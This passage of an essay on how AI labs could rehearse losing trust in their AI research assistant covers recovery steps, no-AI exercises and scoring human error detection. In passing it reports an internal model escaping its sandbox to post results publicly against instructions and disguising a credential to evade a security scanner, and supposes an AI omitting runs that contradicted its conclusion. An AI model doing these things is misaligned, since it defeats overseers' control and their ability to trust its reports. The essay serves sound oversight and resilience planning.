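The other possible substitutes are people. Unlike spare servers, they may get worse at a task they have not done for a year, and they usually improve when an exercise makes them practice it. A team may therefore do better in its second exercise just because it has done the first.

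In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses "capability debris" to mean the loss of human skill and judgment that remains after an organization withdraws an AI. He observes that organizations tend to assume these abilities will return by themselves. His test is whether staff could competently do today, without the system, the task they did before it arrived. This test suits a bank that used to assess loans by hand, but it needs adjusting for the eight researchers, because nobody ever ran their pipeline without the AI. They would have to ask whether they could do the work at all, and whether they could audit work they had never done.

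The idea is plausible, but Frimpong's paper is conceptual and does not measure any loss of skill. One of his two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it was biased against women. He acknowledges that any claim about how the tool affected recruiters' judgment afterwards is an inference, because no verified account exists. His other case, a Dutch system that helped tax officials wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud, is well documented, but it is evidence of lasting harm to the families rather than of officials losing their skills.

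### When past work comes into doubt

Frimpong has a separate term, "data debris", for records that still contain a withdrawn system's classifications. The team's 4,000 labels would be an example, though they are easy to find because they are all in one file. Conclusions are harder to trace, since people build on them and may forget where they came from.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of how quickly an AI's work can spread. The company was testing an internal model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better way to adjust the learning rate during training. Though instructed to post its results only on Slack, it got out of its sandbox and submitted them to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen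 it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model.

The method seems to have worked, so nobody needed to undo anything. Anyone could check this by counting training steps, and the later entries named their source. A mistaken conclusion about whether a model deceives its users could spread through a company just as fast, without an easy check or a named source. Switching to another company's model would not necessarily help, since that model's work might rest on the same mistake.

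The recovery instructions may be in doubt too. If the AI wrote the pipeline, it probably also wrote the guide to running the pipeline without it. That is convenient during an outage, but after a loss of trust the guide is suspect as well. Unlike Google's staff with their emergency call, the eight researchers might find their instructions immediately, but they would then have to wonder whether they were correct. They would have to recheck the guide, even though they need it to recheck anything else.

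*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating every account of finished work as a hypothesis. A separate reviewer should start from the work's goal and the files themselves, and test each claim. Asking the AI that did the work to check it again is less useful, because it has already committed to a plan and tends to miss the same problems. The obvious way to test a recovery guide is to have someone follow it by hand while the AI is still trusted and a missing step is only a nuisance.

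### The comparison with a security breach

Recovering from losing trust in an AI is more like recovering from a computer break-in than from a fire. A company can restore its latest backup after a fire, but after a break-in that backup may contain the intruder's changes, so the company first has to show that it is clean. If the intruder got in six weeks ago, the company may have to use a backup from seven weeks ago and lose everything since. If it cannot tell when the intruder got in, it cannot be sure that any backup is safe.

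The eight researchers would face the same question about dates. They could bring work back one piece at a time, as OpenAI did in response to its 2026 security incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company restored a more limited way of running code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secured environments. The team could likewise start with the conclusions the release depended on, and with the dataset if those conclusions relied on it.

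Both kinds of recovery also depend on records that the suspect AI could not have altered. The researchers caught the omission only because they had raw logs to compare with the report. If the AI had been able to edit the logs, rereading them would have proved little. *AI for Auto-Research* calls for records of where each experiment's results came from. The first practical step in Frimpong's checklist for withdrawing an AI is to freeze its outputs, decision logs and data. Frimpong doubts that many organizations would follow the whole checklist voluntarily, because it would mean producing evidence of their own failures. An AI company might be especially reluctant if the doubtful conclusions had helped justify releasing a model that people were already using.

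A technician can compare a suspect file with a copy known to be good, but a research conclusion has no such copy, so someone has to redo the work. Restoring a backup also doesn't change what the researchers remember. They have spent a year believing the twelve conclusions and choosing new experiments because of them. Even after they set a conclusion aside, it may still influence what they think is worth testing.

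### When distrust is narrow

Withdrawing trust will usually be easier than all this may suggest. In many cases an organization will distrust one model, or one kind of work, and have little reason to doubt anything else. If companies defer to AIs task by task, as Redwood Research expects, they could withdraw trust the same way.

OpenAI's contest model is an example. In another incident, the model split a credential into two disguised pieces so a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added monitoring of whole sessions rather than single actions. It then restored limited access. The model had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Its behavior in the sandbox was no reason to discard that proof, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

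There is also little sign so far that AIs commonly sabotage research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) detected no spontaneous sabotage in its tests, although it described its overall results as mixed.

For narrow distrust, testing whether a team can work without the AI covers most of what the team needs. Every column of the table includes the twelve person-weeks of new experiments, and a team that cannot do those without the AI cannot do the rechecking on top of them. Distrust can even be easier to handle than absence in one respect, because the researchers can still ask the AI where a bug might be and then check for themselves.

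This holds when people can locate the fault by date or type of task and can check the affected work without relying on the AI. If a bug in the reporting code drops every run longer than an hour, the eight researchers can search the logs for long runs, correct the few reports affected and keep the rest. If the AI left out the runs because they contradicted its conclusion, the fault could be in any report where it had contrary results to leave out, and also in the tool, the labels and the recovery guide.

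The team will not know on Monday morning which of these has happened. Until it knows, whoever approves the release should rely only on the two conclusions that a person has reproduced.

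## How to design an exercise without the trusted AI

If a company only switched off its AI for a week, it would have trouble interpreting the result. Researchers might get less done because they had lost skills, or just because they didn't have the right passwords. They might also get as much done as usual by putting off everything difficult until the AI came back. To tell these cases apart, the organizers have to decide several things in advance, starting with what the researchers must still be able to do.

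### What has to keep working

After a research group withdraws trust from an AI, it has to stop the AI safely, check results, make decisions and eventually carry on with its research. These tasks need different skills and have different deadlines, so it makes sense to test them separately.

Stopping the AI is the most urgent task. Someone has to find every job it is running, end each one without corrupting any data, revoke its credentials and save its logs. In the eight-person team, the AI starts the overnight experiments itself, so the only complete list of running jobs may be the one the AI keeps.

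*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends that an organization first specify the error its people must be able to detect, then work out what independent evidence they would still have and whether their skills would last until help arrived. The eight researchers would want to detect runs missing from a report, using the raw logs as evidence. Those logs are less independent than they seem if the researchers can search them only with a tool the AI wrote.

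Checking a result and deciding what to do about it may also require different people. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions grew by about 60% and the list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 submissions instead of 12. An alignment group could similarly have ten people who can rerun an experiment but only one who can tell the release committee what to do when two reruns disagree.

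New research can often wait. Gan and Gan point out that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend a service or get independent help in time. But a plan to wait needs testing too. If the company's fallback is to delay the release, the exercise should include the executive who would have to delay it and require her to put her decision in writing.

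### What to remove, and from whom

Besides the AI researcher, staff may have AI in their code editors, search engines and meeting software. The organizers have to switch off all of this AI but keep the ordinary tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving people in the no-AI group the same interface with the AI features disabled. Otherwise, an unfamiliar editor might slow researchers down, and the organizers could mistake this for the effect of losing AI.

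Alignment researchers have an extra problem because they study AI, and they can't test whether a model deceives its users without running it. A workable rule is that researchers may run experiments on a model but not use it to help with the research. For example, they could ask it test questions, but a person would have to grade the answers.

Asking for volunteers could give a misleading result. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment, started in August 2025, on how much AI speeds up software developers. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup was probably too low as a result. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Volunteers for a withdrawal exercise would probably be the people who manage best without AI, so a company that tested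 only them would overestimate its fallback capacity.

Volunteers are still useful for a first attempt. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Krishnan, who ran Google's disaster tests, advises starting small with whichever teams are willing, since others will join once the exercise proves useful. A company could use volunteers to find faults in its exercise, then choose teams at random to estimate how well the whole group would cope.

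### Duration, warning and stopping early

Gan and Gan recommend testing the whole interval before help arrives, whether help means restoring the AI, training more people or bringing in outside experts. This is often impractical for research. If a new engineer needs four months to become useful, no company will work without AI that long for an exercise. Instead, the company will have to combine a shorter exercise with estimates of how long training takes.

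The exercise should last longer than people can put off their difficult work. If the AI is removed for only one day, as in a trial at the software company Atlassian, a researcher could spend the day reading papers and finishing a draft. Over two weeks, she would probably run out of results the AI had left her and have to produce her own.

How much warning to give depends on what the company wants to learn. With a month's notice, the eight researchers could practice, find their passwords and have the AI write them a detailed guide. Some of this preparation would be useful, but the exercise would then show what they can do after a month of preparing, and a real withdrawal might come without warning. By 2012, Google was taking down groups of data-center machines, infrastructure hubs and whole offices without notice, and staff handled most of these outages painlessly. They had been practicing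 for years, though, and a company whose researchers have never worked without their AI should not start with an unannounced exercise.

Before starting, the organizers should also write down what would end the exercise early, such as a real security incident or a safety decision that cannot wait for the unaided researchers, and name one person who can end it. If they have to restore the AI because nobody can do a task without it, they should record that the team did not meet the standard rather than call the test invalid, because that failure is the test's most useful finding.

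That person also needs a way to reach everyone. After a Microsoft outage in November 2026, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust warned in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that a recovery plan has a fundamental weakness if emergency messages, sign-in and recovery instructions all depend on the provider that is down. If an AI agent manages the group's announcements, the organizers should likewise find another channel and test it beforehand.

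### A procedure for chemical plants

A proposal posted online in 2026 describes how a chemical plant could prove that its staff can run it without AI. The test is whether an institution could manage without AI for 72 hours, under stress, starting this week. The proposal is informal and has no data, but its procedure is more specific than most promises of human oversight.

It begins with triggers, agreed in advance, for taking control away from the AI:

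- Something is wrong with the AI or its inputs. A sensor may have failed, for instance, or the AI's adjustments may be making the plant oscillate.
- The plant is close to a safety limit, or has a serious alarm such as a confirmed leak.
- An operator thinks something is off because the AI's advice conflicts with what she can see, or security staff suspect that someone has tampered with the AI.

If any of these happens, staff immediately switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. The operator at the console can declare the emergency without waiting for an AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate, but they cannot veto an urgent safety decision.

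The plant also sets a target for how quickly people must bring it under safe manual control, and the proposal gives 30 minutes as an example. Afterward, staff find the cause of the fault and check the AI's data and models before restoring any of its authority. The AI returns first as an adviser, while people keep running the plant and compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

In a hypothetical scenario, operators switch off an AI that has helped run a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer, and a junior operator realizes that she has only seen it run without the AI in training slides. The scenario is plausible, but it provides no evidence of how long a real plant would take to recover.

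An AI company could adopt the triggers and named roles with few changes. The third trigger is especially useful for research, because the eight researchers had only a suspicion when they had to act on the Monday. The time limits are harder to transfer. A chemical plant's separate safety systems can bring it to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds, and operators then have to keep it stable. A research group could stop its AI's jobs and freeze a release within 72 hours, but many experiments take longer than that.

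Letting the AI give advice is also riskier in research. An operator can check a suggested temperature against a gauge, but a researcher often has no similar way to check an argument. After a loss of trust, it would be safer to switch the AI off completely. When it is switched back on, it could do the same work as the researchers separately, and they would see its answers only after writing down their own.

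### A ladder of exercises

A company can start with easy exercises and move on to more demanding ones as its staff improve. The six below are ordered roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Exercise | What it can detect | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of a scenario | Gaps in the plan, such as nobody having the authority to stop the AI | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Individual unaided test | Which skills each person still has | Access, approvals and teamwork |
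| Removal from one team | Missing passwords, unwritten steps, reliance on one expert | Whether other teams could help if they had lost the AI too |
| Removal across teams | Shared bottlenecks, such as one engineer whom everybody needs | How people would cope without time to prepare |
| Unannounced removal | How ready people are on an ordinary day | Whether they could manage without the AI's past work |
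| Removal that also bars the AI's past work | Which tools, data and conclusions people can check or rebuild | Errors that nobody thought to look for |

For the first exercise, the eight researchers could spend an afternoon talking through the scenario of the missing runs. Someone would read out what happened on Monday morning, then ask who would stop the AI's jobs, who would call the release committee and what that person would tell the committee. The exercise would be worth the time if it revealed that two people each assumed the other would make the call.

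Tests of individuals can be short and regular. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends occasional unaided tasks for less experienced workers, because these can show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. But a researcher who does well alone may still fail as part of a team, for instance because she cannot get computing time.

Removing the AI from one team at a time is easier to arrange than a larger exercise, but the team can get help from colleagues who still have the AI. Even if those colleagues answer from memory, they have more time to help than they would if they had lost it too. Removing the AI from several teams at once takes away this help and shows whether the teams all depend on the same few experts.

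The last exercise comes closest to the worst kind of distrust. It could be impossible to finish if the AI built most of what the team uses, so the organizers might first bar only one dataset or tool. Before taking away the AI's past work, they should also check that the team can manage without the AI while still using that work.

In all six exercises, somebody tells the researchers that there is a problem, so none tests whether they would have noticed it themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest rehearsing for periods when an AI is producing degraded output as well as when it is unavailable. A company could rehearse degraded output by slipping a few faulty reports into a team's normal work some weeks before a removal. The organizers would have to track each faulty report and withdraw it before anybody relied on it.

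### Workarounds

People who lose an AI tool may quietly find another. The outage that prompted Haber's warning also took down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*, the security vendor CultureAI found that one in eleven Copilot users switched to another AI tool during the outage. Of those who switched, 40% used a free account or a tool that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. These figures imply that roughly one Copilot user in eighty put such data into a tool of this kind.

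A second vendor, Harmonic Security, reported a 120% increase in Copilot users accessing free AI tools. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean a rise from five users to eleven or from 5,000 to 11,000.

Both figures come from companies with something to sell. Harmonic Security (2026) announced expanded protection for Copilot only weeks after the outage. The outage also differed from an exercise. McCallion's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that people lost email, calendars and shared documents at the same time, so some may have had too little to work on to need an AI, while others may have needed one more than usual because their other tools were down. After an earlier Copilot outage, the head of a Texas IT firm told CRN's *Microsoft Copilot Outage Disrupts Users, Company Investigates* that customers were either waiting or using another permitted tool.

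Controlled experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers tell some people to work without AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), 31% of the no-AI group left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers looked for signs such as emojis, bullet points and fragments of a chatbot conversation, and found possible AI use by 6% of the group. They suspected another 7% because the length of their answers had jumped abruptly, as it did for people who were using the AI. The true share might be higher, because this method could miss someone who read an AI's answer and slowly retyped it, or lower, if some people had pasted in their own text.

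In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a software trial with 151 participants, one person in the no-AI group admitted in the exit questionnaire to using AI. The researchers moved that person's result to the AI group. A company could similarly mark such a task as assisted and leave it out of its estimate of unaided work.

Blocking the company's own AI accounts would not be enough, because a researcher facing a deadline could clearly still use a personal account on a phone. Harmonic Security also claims that 64.5% of activity on personal and free AI accounts is work for an employer, though the exact figure deserves the same caution as the vendor's other numbers.

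Before the exercise, the organizers should define what counts as a workaround, block the easy ones on company machines, and log AI use on those machines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining compliance in measurable terms and verifying afterward that the no-AI group did not use AI. A company could count a task as unaided only if nobody working on it consulted an AI, including the AI summary at the top of a search page.

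It also helps if participants can be honest without being punished. Krishnan writes that when a test goes badly, people should focus on fixing the problem instead of reprimanding anyone. A researcher who expects her exercise results to appear in her performance review has a good reason to use her phone during the exercise, and an even stronger reason to hide it.

In a withdrawal exercise, the approved fallback should be a colleague, a manual or a piece of ordinary software. Switching to another AI tool would defeat the purpose, though it makes sense when the usual AI is merely unavailable. Emanuela Zaccone of the security company Sysdig told ITPro that companies should name an approved fallback tool before an outage, so that nobody has to choose one under pressure.

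### Older and rival models

After a real withdrawal of trust, a company might well switch to an older version of its AI or to another company's model, so it makes sense to rehearse that switch in some exercises. Shelby, whose framework for banks gives credit for such a switch, recommends building software so that a firm can replace one provider's model with another's without redesigning the rest of the system. An exercise could show whether the replacement works.

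Letting the eight researchers switch to another model doesn't test whether people can do the work without AI. If they finish their experiments with an older model, they have shown only that they can manage when the newest version is at fault. Finishing with a rival's model shows only that they can manage when they distrust their own company's models but not the rival's.

For AI companies, using a rival's model could mean sending unpublished research to a competitor. A company that plans to do this in an emergency should find out now whether its lawyers and security staff would allow it.

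One exercise can include both tests if the researchers do the unaided work first. They would try a task alone, write down their answer and then repeat the task with the substitute. If they used the substitute first, they would already know what it had found, and their unaided work would look better than it was.

### An illustration with forty people

The following two-week exercise is an invented, untested example. An AI company has an alignment group of forty people in five teams of eight, one of which studies deception. The next release is three months away. The organizers have already held a discussion exercise and fixed the problems it exposed.

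The five teams draw lots for their roles. Three teams, 24 people in all, work without AI. A fourth keeps its AI and does some of the same tasks for comparison. The fifth runs the exercise: two people design the tasks, one coordinates, three observe the unaided teams, and two stay on duty for urgent real work. Google also separates the people who design its tests from those who schedule them. Everyone knows the exercise will happen this quarter, but only the fifth team knows the date.

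In the first week, the unaided teams distrust only the AI's new work. In the second week, they also have to treat its past work as doubtful.

| Days | Task for each unaided team | Standard set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday | Find and stop six harmless practice jobs that an agent has started, cancel its access and save the logs | All six stopped within two hours, with no logs lost |
| Tuesday to Thursday | Review twelve old reports, four of which contain a seeded error | Find at least three errors and reject no more than one sound report |
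| Friday to second Wednesday | Three people rerun a real experiment while the others continue their normal research | Two people can explain and defend the result |
| Second Thursday | Recommend whether to release a model, after contradictory evidence arrives that morning | A written recommendation by 5 p.m., with reasons |
| Second Friday | Compare results with the AI's and review the exercise | A named person responsible for each repair |

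The seeded errors are test data that leaked into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test, a reversed sign and a set of missing runs. Gan and Gan suggest the first three for this kind of review. People on the fifth team have checked all twelve reports by hand, so they know the other eight are sound. Twelve reports are too few for a precise score, but enough to detect a team that approves everything. The team with AI reviews the same reports. If it also misses the reversed sign, that error may be hard to find.

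On the second Monday, the coordinator announces that the AI's fault may go back a year. The three people rerunning the experiment can no longer use the AI's guide, its labels or any of its code that a person has not checked. The coordinator waits until halfway through to announce this because a real team might also discover during its recovery that the fault is older than it thought.

The organizers use several controls:

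- Company machines block AI services, but the researchers keep their usual editors with the AI features turned off.
- During the first week, the person on each team who knows its pipeline best does other unaided work and answers no questions about the pipeline.
- The unaided teams may ask each other for help, but not the team that still has AI.
- Anyone with an urgent real task takes it to the two people on duty, who may use AI and must record what they used it for.
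- At the end of each day, everyone reports any use of AI, with no penalty for admitting it.

The observers write down when each task starts and finishes, where people get stuck and whom they ask. They do not help, even by pointing someone to the right file, because the exercise tests what the eight team members can do on their own.

The coordinator ends the exercise if the company has a real security incident or finds a serious fault in a model that people are using. She pauses a single task if it is about to destroy data or exceed its computing budget. She also stops work at the end of the normal day. Researchers can often hide a shortage of capacity by working until midnight for two weeks, but they could not keep that up for the months a real withdrawal might last.

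Each team has a record sheet for every task. The observer of the deception team might fill one in like this:

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Rerun the experiment on concealed mistakes |
| Standard | Two people can defend the result by Wednesday, 5 p.m. |
| Outcome | Not met by the deadline; one person could defend it |
| People and time | Three people, four working days |
| AI use | One person read an AI summary on a search page on Tuesday; task marked as assisted |
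| Outside help | Asked the same engineer on another team four times |
| Longest delay | Six hours, because nobody knew which data filter the AI had used |
| Effect on decisions | The team recommended a delay because it could not rely on this result |
| Repair | Write down the filter settings; have someone else rerun the experiment from the notes |

On the last Friday, the AI does the same tasks without seeing the researchers' answers, and the researchers compare the two sets. Where the answers differ, someone checks the raw data, since the AI's answer might be the wrong one.

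Everyone then discusses the record sheets. Liu and colleagues suggest asking where useful corrections came from and how long they took to reach the right person. They also warn that a team can appear well coordinated while every difficult case goes to the same specialist. If the same engineer appears on all three sheets for the rerun, a second person should learn what she knows, and she should sit out the next exercise.

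## How to measure the quality of unaided human work

After the two-week exercise, the company would have record sheets for the 24 people who worked without AI. To judge the quality of their work, it should assess three abilities separately: finding errors in research, producing research, and choosing what to research. Someone can be good at one and poor at another. One of the eight researchers might notice a reversed sign within minutes but need a month to build her own experiment, while a colleague who builds experiments quickly might choose ones that nobody needs.

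The abilities also differ in how soon the company can find out who was right. It knows at once whether a reviewer found an error the organizers planted. It may need weeks to learn whether an experimental result holds up, and years to learn whether the experiment was worth running.

People's performance with AI is a poor guide to any of the three. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skills, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) treat people's own abilities and their joint performance with AI as separate things to measure, because joint performance can improve while people's own abilities decline. They would assess individuals on unassisted work, on what they retain, on whether they can apply it to new problems, and on whether they spot errors without prompting.

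### Finding errors

Suppose one reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed reports in a test and 40% of the sound ones, while another rejects 60% of the flawed reports and 5% of the sound ones. A score based only on flawed reports would rank the first reviewer higher despite the many sound reports she rejected, and it would give a perfect mark to anyone who rejected every report.

AI reviewers present the same problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, but it made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, so the system may have caught some of the errors by criticizing almost everything.

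Gan and Gan therefore score reviewers with the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of flawed work that she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that she rejects. The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

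For the reviewer with 80% hits and 40% false alarms, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. For her colleague with 60% hits and 5% false alarms, it is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, so he is much better at telling flawed work from sound work. Someone who guesses rejects flawed and sound reports equally often, so their d′ is zero however many reports they reject.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each report leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Her suspicion varies around one average for sound reports and a higher average for flawed ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. She rejects a report when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same. This is useful because reviewers may well become stricter during an exercise, when they know that someone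 has planted errors.

### What people and an automated checker each contribute

Gan and Gan use the index in a model of an organization whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. In each period, the organization decides how much to spend on practice and training, given what missed errors cost it. They solved the model for three checkers of different quality, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout:

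| Checker | Errors found with the checker | Errors found when the checker first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These are simulated values, and Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters for illustration. Nobody has observed an organization with these detection rates.

The organization in the model bears the full loss from every missed error and knows that skills fade. But when the checker catches nearly everything, an extra hour of human practice prevents few additional errors, so the organization provides less practice. With the best checker, it stops routine practice. Its people then find 21.5% of errors on their own, compared with about 12.6% for people with no training in the task.

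This result depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output, and improving such a tool might lead a company to train people more. Still, an AI company should expect a pattern like the one in the table if its AI reviewers improve and it rarely asks people to review anything alone.

In the intermediate case, people without the checker have a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, their d′ is 1.645. With the checker, their hit rate is 91.1%, for which z is about 1.348, and their d′ rises to 2.993.

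Gan and Gan divide the credit using the square of d′, which in their model measures the total evidence available and can be added across independent sources. The total is 2.993², or 8.96, with the checker and 1.645², or 2.71, without it. The checker therefore supplies 6.25, about 70% of the evidence, and people supply the other 30%. Untrained people would supply 0.25 of that 2.71, and training and practice add 2.46.

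By the same arithmetic, these people would need a d′ of 2.926 to reach a target of finding 90% of errors alone with 5% false alarms. Squaring that gives 8.56, and subtracting the untrained 0.25 leaves 8.31 units of trained skill, about 3.4 times what they have.

They could also tolerate more false alarms. If they rejected 20% of sound work, the same people would find 78.9% of errors instead of 50%, and the 90% target would require 4.26 units of trained skill instead of 8.31. A research group that had just withdrawn trust from its AI could do this by sending more reports back for rechecking. The rechecking would take time, but the group would need less trained skill, which it could not acquire in a week.

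Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker alone on the same cases. If it supplies 6.25 units by itself but adds only 4 when people use it, then either it catches the same errors as people do, or they use it poorly, for instance by accepting its verdict when they have good reason to doubt it. Repeating the checker's test on recent work might also reveal an unnoticed decline.

### Planting errors in sound work

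The organizers can take work that people have verified and plant a known flaw in some of it. Naturally occurring errors make a poor test because they may be rare and nobody has a complete list of them.

People miss many planted errors even in familiar kinds of work. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They had never relied on an AI to review papers, so if the deception team found only a third of the planted errors, that alone would not show that it had lost any skill.

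A short course before the exercise would probably not change the score much. In a single trial described in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane considers this low-certainty evidence.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to the eight researchers' situation. Scientists looked for planted errors in research that an AI agent had done. One group reviewed the work by hand, while the other could question an audit agent, an AI with access to the complete record of the research. The proportion of the scientists' findings that matched a planted error was nine times higher in the group with the audit agent.

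The difference is striking, but Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and the unaided group had only the paper and the code, while the others had an AI that gave them access to far better records. A withdrawal exercise should give unaided reviewers the raw logs and enough time to read them, because otherwise it would partly measure how badly people do without records.

Which errors the organizers plant also affects the result. Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. The eight researchers' AI had also left something out, and they noticed only by comparing its report with the logs, which Litvak's systems could not do. The organizers could plant some omissions that a careful reader might suspect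 from the report alone and others that only the logs would reveal.

A company also needs to control how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak had to replace the first set of errors because the AI systems found them too easily. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and most systems find more of the blatant ones. Without some such grading, reviewers might appear to improve between two exercises only because the second set of errors was easier.

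The supposedly sound work can also contain errors. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 randomly chosen AI papers. They confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, and judged 86 to be substantive. So a company cannot assume that a published paper is an error-free test case. When a reviewer rejects a report that is supposed to be sound, someone should check her reasons before counting the rejection as a false alarm, because she may have found a real error.

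A planted error can also be harmless. If 14 of 100 planted errors made no difference to the conclusion, a perfect reviewer would reject only 86 reports and seem to have missed the other 14.

Even a careful test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones in real papers, or how common each kind is. A company could base some test cases on mistakes it has found in its own AI's work. It should also keep the cases away from its AI systems and write new ones for each exercise, since people remember old cases.

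### How many cases a test needs

The standard error of d′ is roughly how much the estimate would vary if the company repeated the test with new cases. Suppose reviewers see n flawed and m clean cases, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. The usual approximation, which Gan and Gan use, is:

(standard error)² = H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m × φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at the given point. With 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the flawed cases contribute 0.016 and the clean cases 0.045. The square root of the sum is about 0.25.

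A 95% confidence interval for the intermediate organization's unaided d′ of 1.645 would therefore run from about 1.15 to 2.14. That is precise enough to show that its people fall short of the 2.926 they would need to find 90% of errors, but not to detect one period's loss of skill in the model, which lowers d′ by only about 0.1. Estimating how fast skill fades would take more cases or longer gaps between tests.

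Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because false alarms are rare and a few more or fewer change z a lot. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 flawed ones, the standard error falls to 0.16. Organizers would often learn more by verifying additional clean cases than by inventing clever errors.

The two-week exercise had only twelve reports, four of them flawed. A team that just met its standard, by finding three of the flawed reports and rejecting one sound report, would have a d′ of about 1.8 with a standard error of about 0.9. Its true ability could range from little better than guessing to better than the intermediate organization with its checker. The approximation is also rough with so few cases.

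If each report takes an hour to review, splitting 200 reports among the 24 unaided people would take each of them a little over eight hours. The result would describe the group, since no individual would have reviewed enough reports for a useful score. Giving everyone the same twelve reports would produce 288 judgments, but an unusually obvious error would raise everyone's score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* handles this kind of problem by calculating its margins of error from whole papers instead of treating every planted error as independent.

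A cheaper test uses pairs of short experiment designs. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,858 such pairs, built to test AI models. Each pair consists of a design from a published machine-learning paper and a second version, written by an AI pipeline, with one added flaw. The typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changes about 2% of the text. In a fifth of the pairs, the altered experiment changes something else along with the factor under study, so nobody could tell which change caused the result. Graduate-level reviewers checked a sample, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid.

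When someone has to choose the sounder of two designs, being suspicious of everything doesn't help, so the share of correct choices is a fair score. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a person with a d′ of 1.645 would choose correctly about 88% of the time.

The order of the two designs can affect which one a reviewer chooses. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in 66% of presentations but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. People might not have the same weakness, but varying the order is easy. The greater drawback of showing pairs is that the reviewer knows one design has a flaw, whereas nobody told the eight researchers that there was anything to find in their AI's reports.

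### Producing research

To compare research done with and without AI, the organizers need tasks of similar difficulty. People who are not taking part could estimate how long each task would take without AI, and the organizers could pair tasks with similar estimates. Half the teams would then do the first task of a pair with AI and the second without, and the other half would do the reverse. If one task turned out to be harder, the extra difficulty would affect both conditions equally.

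Graders should not know whether a team used AI, because their opinion of AI could influence the grade. AI prose is often easy to recognize even with the names removed, so teams could submit their question, method, code, results and conclusion in a fixed form with strict length limits. Graders would then check whether the code does what the method describes and whether the results support the conclusion.

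Graders will still disagree. Reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and Cochrane found little evidence that training reviewers helps. At least two people should therefore grade each piece of work, and the company should give more weight to checks with a definite answer than to overall impressions.

AI graders would be cheap, but they tend to make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes. A company rehearsing the loss of trust in its AI also can't sensibly use that AI to grade how well people did without it.

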